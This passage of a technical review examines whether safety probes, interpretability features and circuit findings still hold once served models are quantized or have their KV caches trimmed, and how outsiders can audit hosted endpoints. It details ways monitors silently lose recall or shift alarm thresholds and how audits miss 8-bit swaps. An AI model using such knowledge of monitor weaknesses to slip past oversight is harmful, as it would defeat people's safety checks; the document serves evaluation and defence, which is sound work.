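A less laborious repair doesn't need labelled examples. A researcher runs the same prompts through the original and modified models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. The unchanged probe then receives the mapped activations:

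$$\text{score}=h(A\,\phi')$$

Here φ′ is the activation in the modified model, A is the map and h is the original probe. For instance, if fine-tuning had swapped two directions in the activation vector, A would swap them back.

Of the 216 cells in the grid, 105 did not need repair and this method repaired the other 111. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations failed, as did random rotations, so the result wasn't an artefact of adding a map. The standard for a repair was lenient, because a probe had to recover only half of its lost AUC or exceed 0.70, but the actual recoveries were much better. The personal-information probes returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

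The grid seems to have covered only fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show that the map would repair the rare losses from quantization. The map also requires activations from both versions of the model. A host that quantizes an open-weight model can easily obtain them, but an outsider testing a commercial service can't.

### Why the two results may be compatible

At 8 bits, features and probes both survived almost intact. The results conflict at 4 bits, where only 12.4% of Gemma's features survived but probes were hardly affected. Duan didn't test both features and probes on the same quantized model, so any explanation of the conflict is partly conjecture.

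The most obvious difference is the quantization method. In the feature study, a single scale covered a whole output channel, often thousands of weights, so one large weight made the rounding coarser for all the others. NF4, the 4-bit bitsandbytes format, is much closer to what hosts use. It normally gives each block of 64 weights its own scale and has more levels near zero, where most weights lie. The 46% rise in perplexity at 4 bits suggests that the feature study's rounding was unusually damaging, so a smaller share of features probably survived than would with NF4.

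The two studies also judge damage by different standards. Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, and its AUC is 0.95. If rounding adds enough random noise to reduce the correlation between old and new scores to 0.9, the AUC falls to about 0.907. The probe would not survive by the feature study's standard, but a loss of 0.043 isn't a large drop by the probe study's. The different standards explain only small differences in the results, however. At a correlation of 0.8, the AUC would fall by about 0.09, and the average correlation for Gemma's features at 4 bits was 0.49.

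Another possible explanation is that probes behave like the strongest features. Researchers choose a probe's direction to separate two kinds of prompt, and the probe can combine evidence from the whole activation vector, so that some errors cancel. An autoencoder learns thousands of features, many of them weak. Gemma's features also output zero until their input passes a threshold, so a small error can switch a weak feature on or off. This explanation is consistent with features that have high peak activations surviving, but neither study tests it.

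The feature study used every token of an encyclopedia text, while the probe study used only the last token of a chat prompt. Rounding may affect these positions differently.

A small experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Both studies took activations from layer 12 of a Gemma-2-2B model, so a researcher could quantize one such model with NF4 and apply the probes and the autoencoder to the same prompts, then repeat the test with the label-free map. If the features recovered after mapping, rounding must have shifted the activations in a consistent way. If they didn't, rounding had probably added noise or changed what the model computes.

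### Counting neurons

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) looked for internal damage by examining individual neurons, the units in a model's feed-forward layers. They studied six models with 2.7 to 7 billion weights, using the same 8-bit and 4-bit bitsandbytes methods as the probe study, and concluded that no change was drastic enough to discourage quantization.

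Quantization barely changed the share of dead neurons, whose activation stays at or near zero across a whole dataset. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, the share was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits, and the changes in the other models were equally small. The models' confidence also matched their accuracy about as well as it did before quantization, with some variation between tasks.

The number of salient neurons, those that contribute most to a prediction, changed more. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 at 4 bits in Mistral-7B, and rose from 1,280 to 1,393 in Llama-2-7B. Most of Mistral's change was in its first layer, where the number fell from 513 to 142. Redundancy also changed in different directions across models. Phi-2 had fewer pairs of highly correlated neurons after quantization, and Llama-2-7B had slightly more.

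These counts are too coarse to confirm that a particular finding still holds. A model could have 1,000 salient neurons before quantization and 1,000 after, with none in common. The counts also don't show how neurons work together, which circuit discovery at low precision is meant to find. Most of the accuracy losses in the study were between 1% and 4%, but Llama-2-7B lost 14% at 4 bits on a task that involved recognizing toxic comments.

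### A stable AUC and a shifted alarm

The stakes are higher when a probe is part of a live service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes being used in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. If a probe's score exceeds a fixed threshold, the system can intervene instead of continuing its answer.

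Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of errors on a validation set. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless. The right threshold therefore depends on the exact distribution of scores, which quantization can change.

AUC doesn't reveal such a change if every score shifts by the same amount, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless requests have an average score of 0 and harmful ones 2.33, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of harmless requests and 75% of harmful ones. If quantization lowers every score by 0.5, the same threshold flags only 57% of harmful requests. If it raises every score by 0.5, the threshold flags about 13% of harmless ones. The AUC is 0.95 in all three cases.

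A report that quantization leaves the separation between two groups unchanged has the same limitation, because the separation would also stay the same if both groups moved by an equal amount. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) gives one such result, a separation score of 1.32 for Dolphin-2.9 at both 16 and 4 bits.

Duan's probe study includes a more practical measure, recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful examples caught when the threshold allows, say, 1% false alarms. For three of the four probes, it fell more than AUC:

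| Probe | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Refusal-compliance | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

These figures pool all the modifications, and two thirds of the cells involve fine-tuning. Duan doesn't report recall separately for quantization, so the 1.9% rate of large drops in AUC is not evidence that quantized models keep their recall. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that more problems showed up in recall than in AUC after probes were moved from one model to another, though switching models is a much bigger change than rounding.

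Even recall at a fixed false-positive rate can hide a change in when a probe raises an alarm, because researchers normally choose a new threshold for the modified model, whereas a host may keep the old one. To find out what users would experience, an evaluator should keep the threshold fixed and compare false alarms and missed requests before and after the modification.

That test needs enough harmless examples. If a threshold produces false alarms 5% of the time, there is a 4.8% chance of seeing none in 59 independent examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) therefore gives 59 as the minimum for setting a threshold with 95% confidence that false alarms stay within 5%. By the same calculation, the minimum for a 1% limit is 299. Duan's test sets had at most 300 examples, about half of them harmless, so the recall figures at a 1% false-alarm rate depend on one or two of the highest-scoring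 harmless prompts.

Khatri's experiments come closest to testing a fixed threshold. When batch size or number format changed, the probes' verdicts at the twentieth generated token changed in both directions almost equally often (6,671 times one way and 6,813 the other), which suggests that the scores didn't drift in one direction. But the weights were not quantized, and the probes classified film reviews and spam, where a few extra false alarms matter little.

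Gemini's probes also use all the tokens of a prompt, unlike Duan's, and a prompt can be a million tokens long. Some of the designs that Kramár and colleagues tested take the highest score of any token. With a threshold chosen on shorter prompts, one of these gave false alarms on 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of very long ones, presumably because more tokens mean more chances of a high score. The design they selected for further work averages scores over short windows before taking the highest, and its false alarm rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%.

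Rounding errors could have a similar, smaller effect on a maximum even if they average zero, because the highest of many scores is likely to be one that the errors pushed up. Duan's probes can't be used to test for this effect because they use a single token. A host whose probe takes the maximum of many scores should therefore include long harmless prompts when checking a quantized model's alarm rate.

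### The last prompt token and a trimmed cache

None of these experiments evicted entries from the KV cache. If Duan's probes were tested with eviction, the result would depend on when the software evicts entries. This is an inference from the order of the steps, since no experiment here measured it.

A policy such as SnapKV needs the attention from the end of the prompt to decide which cache entries to delete. In the simplest arrangement, the model processes the whole prompt with a complete cache, and the software trims the cache just before the model starts to answer. The activation at the last prompt token and the probe's score are therefore identical with and without eviction. Comparing these scores would show perfect agreement even if eviction removed every token of a safety instruction, because the deletion would affect the model only while it writes its answer.

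There are several exceptions. If a host trims a system prompt's cache in advance, the model processes the user's request with an already incomplete cache. The same happens with the second message in a conversation if the host trimmed the cache after the first. With FastKV, the later layers never receive most of the prompt's tokens, so a probe at one of those layers may be affected immediately.

To test a probe under eviction, an evaluator should therefore also take activations during the answer and at the end of later user messages. The evaluator should first give both configurations the same prewritten answer and trim the cache in only one, which isolates the effect on the activations. Khatri found that verdicts changed mainly where the generated text had diverged, so if each configuration generates its own answer, the evaluator can't tell whether eviction affected the activations or only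 the words. A second test with freely generated answers then shows how often the host's alarms would change in practice.

Probes on the response may need more attention than probes on the prompt, even without eviction. In a small check of 12 cells, modifying the model reduced the AUC of Duan's probes by 0.082 on the response and 0.030 on the prompt.

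## Experiments on attention heads and circuits under eviction and low precision

Eviction deletes cached data that attention heads read, so it can undermine findings about heads more directly than findings about probes. For example, researchers may have shown that a head retrieves facts from earlier in a text. If a host deletes a fact from that head's part of the cache, the head can't retrieve it, even though the model's weights are the same.

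### How researchers show what a head does

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one detail. The clean prompt might give a door code as 4729 and the corrupt prompt as 8153, and both end with the same question. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but swaps in one head's output from the corrupt run. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the model's raw score for the token "4", which starts the right code, minus its score for "8". If the swap lowers the difference from 5 to 2, the head's output accounts for 3 of the 5 points.

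Ablation needs only one prompt. The researcher replaces the head's output with zeros, with its average over many texts, or with its output on an unrelated text, and measures how far the right answer's score falls. To test a whole circuit's faithfulness, meaning whether it preserves the behaviour on its own, the researcher ablates everything outside it. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that faithfulness scores depend on the type of ablation, and that changing the type can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

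Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy information from the input to the output. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) concludes that they are the main reason a model can pass the "needle in a haystack" test, which requires finding one sentence hidden in a long document. In *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), models with ablated retrieval heads lost track of names, format requirements and their own reasoning.

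These findings depend on the head being able to read the relevant token. If the host has evicted the door code from a head's cache, the head's output will be nearly the same on the clean and corrupt prompts, unless information about the code has already passed into later tokens. Patching or ablating the head then has almost no effect on the answer. The original finding still describes what the head can do when the token is in its cache, but not how it behaves in the served model.

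Most findings about attention heads concern individual query heads, but eviction acts on key-value heads. In many current models, several query heads share one key-value head, which is a single set of keys and values. Deleting a token from a key-value head hides it from every query head in the group. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) counts 288 such groups in Qwen3-8B. To know whether a published head can still read a token, a researcher must check whether the token is still in the cache for that head's group.

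### What eviction takes from each head

Kang and Yoo measured how much attention each head of Llama-3.1-8B loses on LongBench when SnapKV deletes cache entries. They ran the model with the full cache, saved the queries it produced while answering, and calculated how much attention those queries gave to entries that SnapKV would have deleted. With 128 tokens kept per head, this share averaged 16.7%, with a median of 9.4% and a 90th percentile of 43% across texts, layers and heads. An average over heads therefore understates the risk to a finding about a single head, since that head might have lost nearly half of its attention.

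This budget is severe. Average input length in LongBench's datasets ranges from about 1,200 to 18,400 tokens, so a head kept roughly 10% of the text at the shortest average length and 0.7% at the longest. The calculation also used queries from an intact model, but eviction would have changed the queries in later layers.

Researchers can use missed attention mass to choose which heads to test, but not to determine whether a finding still holds. One alternative rule missed 11.5% less attention than SnapKV but scored 1.73 points lower on LongBench. It kept runs averaging 1.8 tokens, compared with 10.4 for SnapKV, and Kang and Yoo suggest that a model needs unbroken spans to copy an answer.

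Heads also differ in how well they work with a small cache budget. *ChampionKV* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes heads that concentrate their attention on a few tokens from heads that spread it over many. A few cache entries can cover most of a concentrated head's attention but not a dispersed head's. A retrieval head probably concentrates its attention while it copies a fact, so a small budget could be enough for it, but only if the eviction policy kept the right tokens before the question arrived.

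Some policies give heads very different budgets. In *Fast KVzip*, Kim, Han and Yun (2026) trained small networks to predict how much attention each cache entry would receive if the model had to repeat the text, and kept the entries with the highest predictions. When they kept 36% of the cache in Qwen2.5-7B-1M, about half of the 112 key-value heads, mostly in early layers, kept very little, so the other half must have kept about 70% on average. The heads that kept less than 5% retained mainly punctuation and line breaks.

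Yet the method came close to full-cache performance on most tasks at budgets of 30–40%. So a model can behave much as before even when half of its key-value heads have lost nearly all of the earlier text. This loss would be a serious problem for a finding that an early head tracks names across a long document. It matters less for retrieval heads if the trained networks rate them as important, and having a model repeat a text should reveal them. Kim and colleagues didn't compare their results with a list of known retrieval heads.

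Eviction can also make a model fail at retrieval. *AnchorKV*, a storage method that shares its name with Ni and Lao's defence, reports an average needle-test score of 0.18 for the best eviction method it tested, compared with 0.99 for the full cache. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. Rounding can leave retrieval intact even at very low precision. In *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026), five models found the hidden fact every time in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, with keys and values stored at about 2 bits per number. Neither test measured individual heads, and a model could score perfectly even if a retrieval head had become weaker, as long as others made up for it.

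### Keeping a fact in chosen heads

In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled which heads could read a fact. They inserted a statement such as "Let zq = 4729" into reasoning that a model had written for mathematics problems, continued the text for 1,536 tokens, and then asked a question that required the value. The software trimmed the cache 15 times during the continuation. They kept the fact in the cache for some of Qwen3-4B's key-value heads and evicted it for the others, and tested each combination on 250 to 500 texts.

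| Heads that kept the fact | How often the model gave the value |
|---|---|
| Best single head | 3% |
| Second-best single head | 1% |
| Those two heads together | 60% |
| Three heads | 83% |
| All eight heads | 99% |

Only three of the eight heads held a usable trace of the fact on their own. Qwen3-4B has eight key-value heads in every layer, and keeping the fact in "all eight" kept it everywhere. A "head" in this experiment therefore seems to mean the group of heads that share a number across all layers. Most published findings about heads concern a smaller unit.

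If the two best heads had worked independently, they would have produced the value together about 4% of the time instead of 60%. One explanation is that the model answers correctly only if each correct digit outscores all the alternatives, so two contributions can be enough when neither is enough alone. In a related test that supports this, the researchers put two facts in different heads, asked a question that needed both, and measured how much of the correct answer's lost log-probability the surviving copies restored. One fact alone restored 10% and the other 16%, while both together restored 31%, only slightly more than the sum.

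Because of this redundancy, the model can still use a fact that eviction has removed from most heads, provided that the right two or three keep a copy. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, 2026) found the limit of this protection in synthetic tasks, where hallucinations rose sharply near a compression ratio of 0.9 as the tokens needed for the answer began to disappear from every head.

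But redundancy also makes a single head's importance depend on the configuration. The second-best head's copy of the fact adds one percentage point when no other head has a copy, and 57 points when the best head has one too. A researcher who measures a head's importance with a full cache learns it only for the case where every other head can read everything.

In the pinning experiment, the head loses one fact and keeps the rest of its function, so the experiment is not an ablation. It also covers only one model, and Wang and colleagues say which heads carry a fact varies between models.

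Eviction policies differ greatly in how much redundancy they leave, and the compression ratio doesn't show this difference. Random Attention, proposed in the same study, always keeps the prompt and evicts the model's own reasoning at random, separately in each head. Of the tokens between 1,000 and 2,000 positions old, a given head still held 18.8%, and 77.6% remained in at least one head. Under TriAttention, which predicts future attention, a given head held 12.7%, but only 19.9% remained in at least one head, because the heads kept nearly the same tokens.

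SnapKV doesn't protect the prompt from eviction. In the logged runs, a given head kept 11–22% of the prompt's tokens, and 32–42% of them survived in at least one head. Keeping the whole prompt raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on mathematics problems under SnapKV from 70.3% to 82.9%. An evaluator should find out whether the host protects the prompt before testing any head that attends to instructions.

On ordinary mathematics, copies in different heads mattered little because the model restates intermediate results as it works. Random eviction scored 87.4% when each head kept different tokens and 87.1% when all heads kept the same ones. A fact stated only once is much more likely to be lost. When the researchers put a passcode in the text once, 57 rounds of eviction before the question, the model never reproduced it under Random Attention and reproduced it 0.4% of the time under SnapKV. Under R-KV,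 which penalizes entries similar to those already in the cache, the model reproduced it 84% of the time. A restriction that a user mentions once in a long conversation is probably more like the passcode than like an intermediate result.

### When other heads compensate

Even with a full cache, ablating a head can underestimate its contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after one layer of attention heads was ablated, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation as the difference between a head's direct contribution to a logit and the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

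Eviction could raise a head's measured effect, as well as lower it, without affecting the head itself. Suppose the head still holds the fact, but the heads that would compensate for its ablation have lost it. Ablating the head would then cause the full drop of 0.5, making it look two and a half times as important as before.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that other heads compensate after an ablation. It examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". All seven heads that followed the paper's predicted pattern were counterweights, meaning that they already counteract the main heads in the intact model. Removing the main heads also removes some of this opposition, which would look like repair even if no head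 had taken on a new function. Under either explanation, one head's measured effect depends on other heads, so an evaluator can't assume that it will stay the same after eviction.

### A changed circuit or a broken instrument

Low precision raises a problem like the one with the frozen autoencoders, because a failed test may mean that the circuit has changed or that the method can no longer detect it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the second possibility in *PAHQ*. They used ACDC, an automated method that treats a model as a network of components. It removes connections one at a time and discards those whose removal hardly changes the output, and the rest form the circuit.

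At 32-bit precision, ACDC ranked the connections in GPT-2's known IOI circuit above the others with an AUC of 0.98. Rounding all weights and activations to 8 bits reduced the AUC to 0.53, little better than guessing. On a task about documentation in Python code, the same rounding reduced it from 0.95 to 0.47.

This probably happens because rounding can erase the small effect of a single connection. In the 8-bit e4m3 format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 1 apart. If a connection raises an activation from 8 to 8.3, the software stores 8 with or without the connection. ACDC then can't tell this connection from an irrelevant one, although many such connections together may determine the answer.

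The researchers' remedy, PAHQ, keeps the attention head being tested at 32 bits and the others at 8. This restored the AUC to 0.96 on the IOI task and 0.89 on the documentation task. Since ACDC could find nearly the whole circuit with most heads at 8 bits, its earlier failure was probably a problem with measurement. With the other heads at 4 bits, however, the AUC was only 0.61.

PAHQ also keeps everything outside the attention heads at 16 bits, so some of the improvement may come from a model that is less damaged overall rather than from a more sensitive test. The main experiments cover only GPT-2 and two even smaller models.

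A researcher can avoid much of this problem by testing the circuit already found at high precision instead of searching for it again. The researcher can ablate everything outside that circuit in the quantized model. Ablating many components together has a much larger effect than ablating one connection, so rounding is less likely to hide it. If the host rounds only the weights, the researcher can also load the rounded weights and do all the calculations at 32 bits. This keeps the errors in the weights but removes the rounding that made ACDC fail. If the circuit fails in this setting too, it has probably changed.

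### No published rerun under eviction

No published study appears to have repeated a retrieval-head or circuit finding with a trimmed cache, so it is unknown whether such findings still hold. The pinning experiment shows that single-head results could change, but it didn't start from a published head finding. Good performance after eviction doesn't show that a finding holds, since a model can reach the same answer through different heads.

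*Logit-Contribution Scoring* suggests that a host could keep the full cache for the 10 highest-scoring of Qwen3-8B's 288 key-value groups and compress the others more heavily, but states that it didn't test this. A test would have to compare evicting the top groups with evicting random ones, on several retrieval tasks and on unrelated skills such as arithmetic. The paper also warns that methods for detecting retrieval heads disagree, so a policy based on one list could trim heads that another method identifies as important.

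If hosts adopted such a policy, findings about the protected heads would be more likely to carry over than findings about the other heads, because the protected heads would still attend to the whole text.

### Testing one head finding under eviction

Anyone with an open-weight model and a description of the host's policy can run the missing experiment. For example, to test the claim that a certain head retrieves door codes, the evaluator writes several hundred conversations, each with a different code in the first message and a question about it in the second. The host trims the cache between the two messages. The evaluator first repeats the original ablation with the full cache, because a finding that fails there needs no further test.

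The evaluator next emulates eviction with an attention mask. They run the host's policy on the first message and record which tokens each key-value head in each layer would keep. For every later token, the mask sets the scores of the entries the policy would delete to minus infinity, which removes them from the head's output exactly as deletion would. The mask must not affect the first message, which the model processed before eviction. The remaining tokens must also keep the positions the host's software gives them. Hwang and colleagues used this kind of masked run as the ground truth for judging faster estimates.

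The evaluator then ablates the head again with the mask in place and compares the two effects. The possible outcomes look like this, with hypothetical logit differences between the right code and a wrong one:

| Cache | Outcome | Intact model | Head ablated | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Original finding | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Trimmed | The finding carries over | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
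| Trimmed | Other heads now retrieve the code | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Trimmed | The head has lost its backups | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Trimmed | No head can retrieve the code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing only the model's answers would barely distinguish the second row from the third, although the head has stopped contributing in the third. Ablating the head has zero effect in both the third row and the last, so an ablation alone would not show that the model can still produce the code in only one of them. The evaluator therefore needs four measurements, with the head intact and ablated under both the full and the trimmed cache.

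It also helps to record whether the head's cache still holds the code. If the code is still there but the effect has disappeared, something else must be the cause, perhaps a changed query. Ananthanarayanan likewise distinguishes tokens the cache retains from tokens the model can still access. As controls, the evaluator can ablate other heads in the same layer and evict the same number of tokens at random.

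If the evaluator ablates a head by replacing its output with its average, that average may differ between the full and trimmed caches, and the same replacement can disturb the model more with one cache than with the other. Running the test once with a shared average and once with a separate average for each cache would show whether the choice of average affects the conclusion.

For a rounded cache, the evaluator rounds the keys and values instead of masking them. *HeadQ* (2026) measures the change in a head's attention with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

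$$\text{attention KL}=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{\hat p_j}$$

Here p is a token's share of attention with the exact keys, and p̂ is its share with the rounded keys. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical and about 0.12 if two tokens' shares move from 50–50 to 73–27. If it stays near zero but the head's measured effect changes, the evaluator should look at the value vectors or at other components.

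Finally, the evaluator checks the emulation against the real serving software by sending both the same tokens and comparing their next-token probabilities, first with full caches and then with trimmed ones. The full-cache difference shows how much the two engines' outputs differ because of ordinary rounding. If the difference grows noticeably with trimmed caches, the mask probably doesn't match what the host deletes, and the ablation results don't apply to the served model.

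Comparing benchmark accuracy would be too weak a check, because an emulation could match the host's accuracy while getting the contents of the head's cache wrong. The Random Attention policy scored 87.4% in its developers' own engine and 86.4% in vLLM, which is reassuring about the model's behaviour. But random eviction with the same tokens in every head scored 87.1%, even though each head had very different tokens to read than under the Random Attention policy.

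## What outsiders can learn from provider documents and from testing endpoints

To emulate a host's settings, an evaluator needs to know what they are. People outside the company can usually look for this information in what the provider publishes, or by sending requests to an endpoint, the address where a hosted model receives requests and returns text. Published documents describe the system the provider intends to run, while tests show how the running system behaves but rarely why it behaves that way.

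### What providers publish

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They also scored seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, that offer models from several developers. A company got credit for a property only if an outsider could confirm it from documents, terms of service or ordinary API responses.

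| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| A version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Terms of service that leave room for outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that general model names currently lead to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the evaluated snapshot | 1 of 9 |
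| A way to verify that the model answering is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model that users can request by name. Many users instead request a general name, called an alias, and the provider decides which version to serve. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Seven of the nine companies also run a chatbot alongside their API, and none publishes which snapshot the chatbot uses at a given time. A regulator who sees a problem in a chatbot therefore can't tell whether the API has it too.

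Most of these companies test their models for safety and publish figures, but an outsider can't connect the figures to the system that answers a request. One person scored the companies, and a second checked whether the evidence supported each score without rescoring them. The evidence dates from about May 2026. A zero means only that public evidence is missing, since a company may keep exact private records of every configuration it runs.

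*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reached a similar result for seven developers and six hosts. It looked for three things in public documents: a versioned name for the evaluated model, an API identifier for the version that answers, and an account of which changes lead to new tests or limit earlier safety claims. No provider had all three. The paper shares its central terms, "silent updates" and "chain of custody", with Abraham and Bucknall's study and probably covers many of the same companies, so it is unsafe to count the two as independent confirmations.

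The ICML paper also reports four small endpoint tests. Three cover differences between endpoints for the open-weight model DeepSeek V3, differences between languages in a single deployment, and changes in the answers to fixed prompts over 30 days with deterministic settings. The other covers answers that steer a user away from a harmful request without refusing it, which a simple refusal count would miss. Behaviour could vary in all these ways, but the researchers could not trace the variation to a cause because no public information linked the endpoints to a particular evaluated version. The language result suggests that, even when evaluators know the configuration, a refusal rate measured in English may not hold for the same system in another language.

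### Which version a safety report describes

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. OpenAI's forty-page card for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card linking the two sets of names. An auditor who measures a different refusal rate from the one in the card can't tell whether the model has changed or the card described another version.

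Anthropic is the only partial exception. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 identifies the final released snapshot as the version it evaluated, and each Anthropic model name since the Claude 4.6 generation refers to one fixed version. However, some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate the worst a model could do, but the figures may not describe any system that users can reach. The scorecard included no newer Anthropic card, so it is unclear whether cards for later models identify the evaluated version more fully.

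### Why a snapshot name leaves the configuration open

A snapshot name identifies the model's weights at most. A host could run one snapshot on two groups of machines, with a 16-bit cache on the first and an FP8 cache on the second, evict cache entries only at busy hours, and still truthfully attach the same snapshot name to every response. In the vLLM tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, the choice between two FP8 cache formats alone changed the share of lost refusals from 7% to 30%, so a setting that the name doesn't specify can matter for safety. A fixed random seed or a temperature of zero doesn't solve this problem, because these controls reduce variation between requests but don't keep the rest of the system constant.

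The company that hosts a model can also add whole components. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a default content filter to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. In *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the same model name gave different refusals on two routes through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. About one refusal in ten on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged system prompt. The caller can't tell whether the model invented the rule or a hidden layer supplied it. The post covers one model name and one router, so it shows that such a difference can occur but is little evidence of how common it is.

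Two hosts in the scorecard disclose more than a model's name. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts that stated a precision for each model. It lists gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in the 4-bit format MXFP4, while Groq offers the same model without stating a precision. Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if even one bit of them changes. An evaluator who records the hash can check later that the files are identical. But the hash covers only the files, so it may stay the same when the server adjusts a setting while running, such as how much of the cache to keep under heavy load.

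Hosts reveal more about precision than the count of one in seven suggests, because OpenRouter also publishes information about the hosts it forwards to. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 endpoints for two recent open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. According to the hosts' own metadata and documentation, four used 16-bit weights, fifteen used FP8 and eight used 4-bit floating-point formats, so 23 of the 27 endpoints with a stated precision used 8 bits or fewer. The other ten stated no precision. Two models on one router are a narrow sample, and the list covers only the hosts' claims about weights, not the cache, but it suggests that a safety test on 16-bit weights often describes a version that few users of open-weight models reach.

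### Comparing samples of text

If a host doesn't disclose its configuration, an outsider can compare the distribution of its responses, meaning how often each possible response occurs, with that of a trusted copy of the model. Comparing single responses isn't enough, because a model at an ordinary temperature can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several responses to each prompt from both systems and measure how well the responses agree. In their preferred version, the agreement between two responses is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the systems is

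$$\text{distance}=A_{PP}+A_{QQ}-2A_{PQ}$$

Here A with subscript PP is the average agreement between two reference responses to the same prompt. The subscript QQ means two endpoint responses, and PQ means one of each. Suppose the reference answers a question with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the endpoint answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two reference answers agree 82% of the time, two endpoint answers 52%, and one of each 58%. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 1.16 = 0.18. If both systems answered "yes" 90% of the time, the distance would be zero.

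Small samples differ by chance, so the test needs a threshold. The auditor can set one by shuffling the responses between the two groups many times and counting how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones. The auditor reports a difference if this happens less than 5% of the time.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the median power was 77.4% across changes that included quantized weights and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text). The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code when the prompts were encyclopedia passages, so a change made for one purpose can show up in unrelated text.

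Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta released. If the false-alarm rate was 5%, as in the simulations, chance would account for only one or two of these. Some endpoints were further from the reference than a different language model would have been.

A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse or less safe, because the test doesn't identify the cause of the difference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of comparison to Mistral-7B on a Hugging Face service and found a difference in every trial. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each response. Once the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials. Some of the eleven Llama endpoints may also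 have differed in ways that no user would notice.

### What the tests miss at 8 bits

Zhu and colleagues' method needs only one response per prompt from the endpoint. For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 responses on a local copy of the model, then ranks the endpoint's response among them by how unexpected its words are to that copy. If the endpoint runs the same model, its response is equally likely to have any rank. If the endpoint's responses mostly rank near one end across 100 prompts, the models differ.

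The researchers simulated hosts that send some share of requests to a quantized model and the rest to the original. The scores below are the test's power averaged over all shares from 0% to 100%. A test that flagged hosts at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| Model | 4-bit weights, rank test | 4-bit weights, text agreement | 8-bit weights, rank test | 8-bit weights, text agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
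| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank test detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral no better than chance, so an audit of this size would be unlikely to reveal that a host had switched either model to 8-bit weights.

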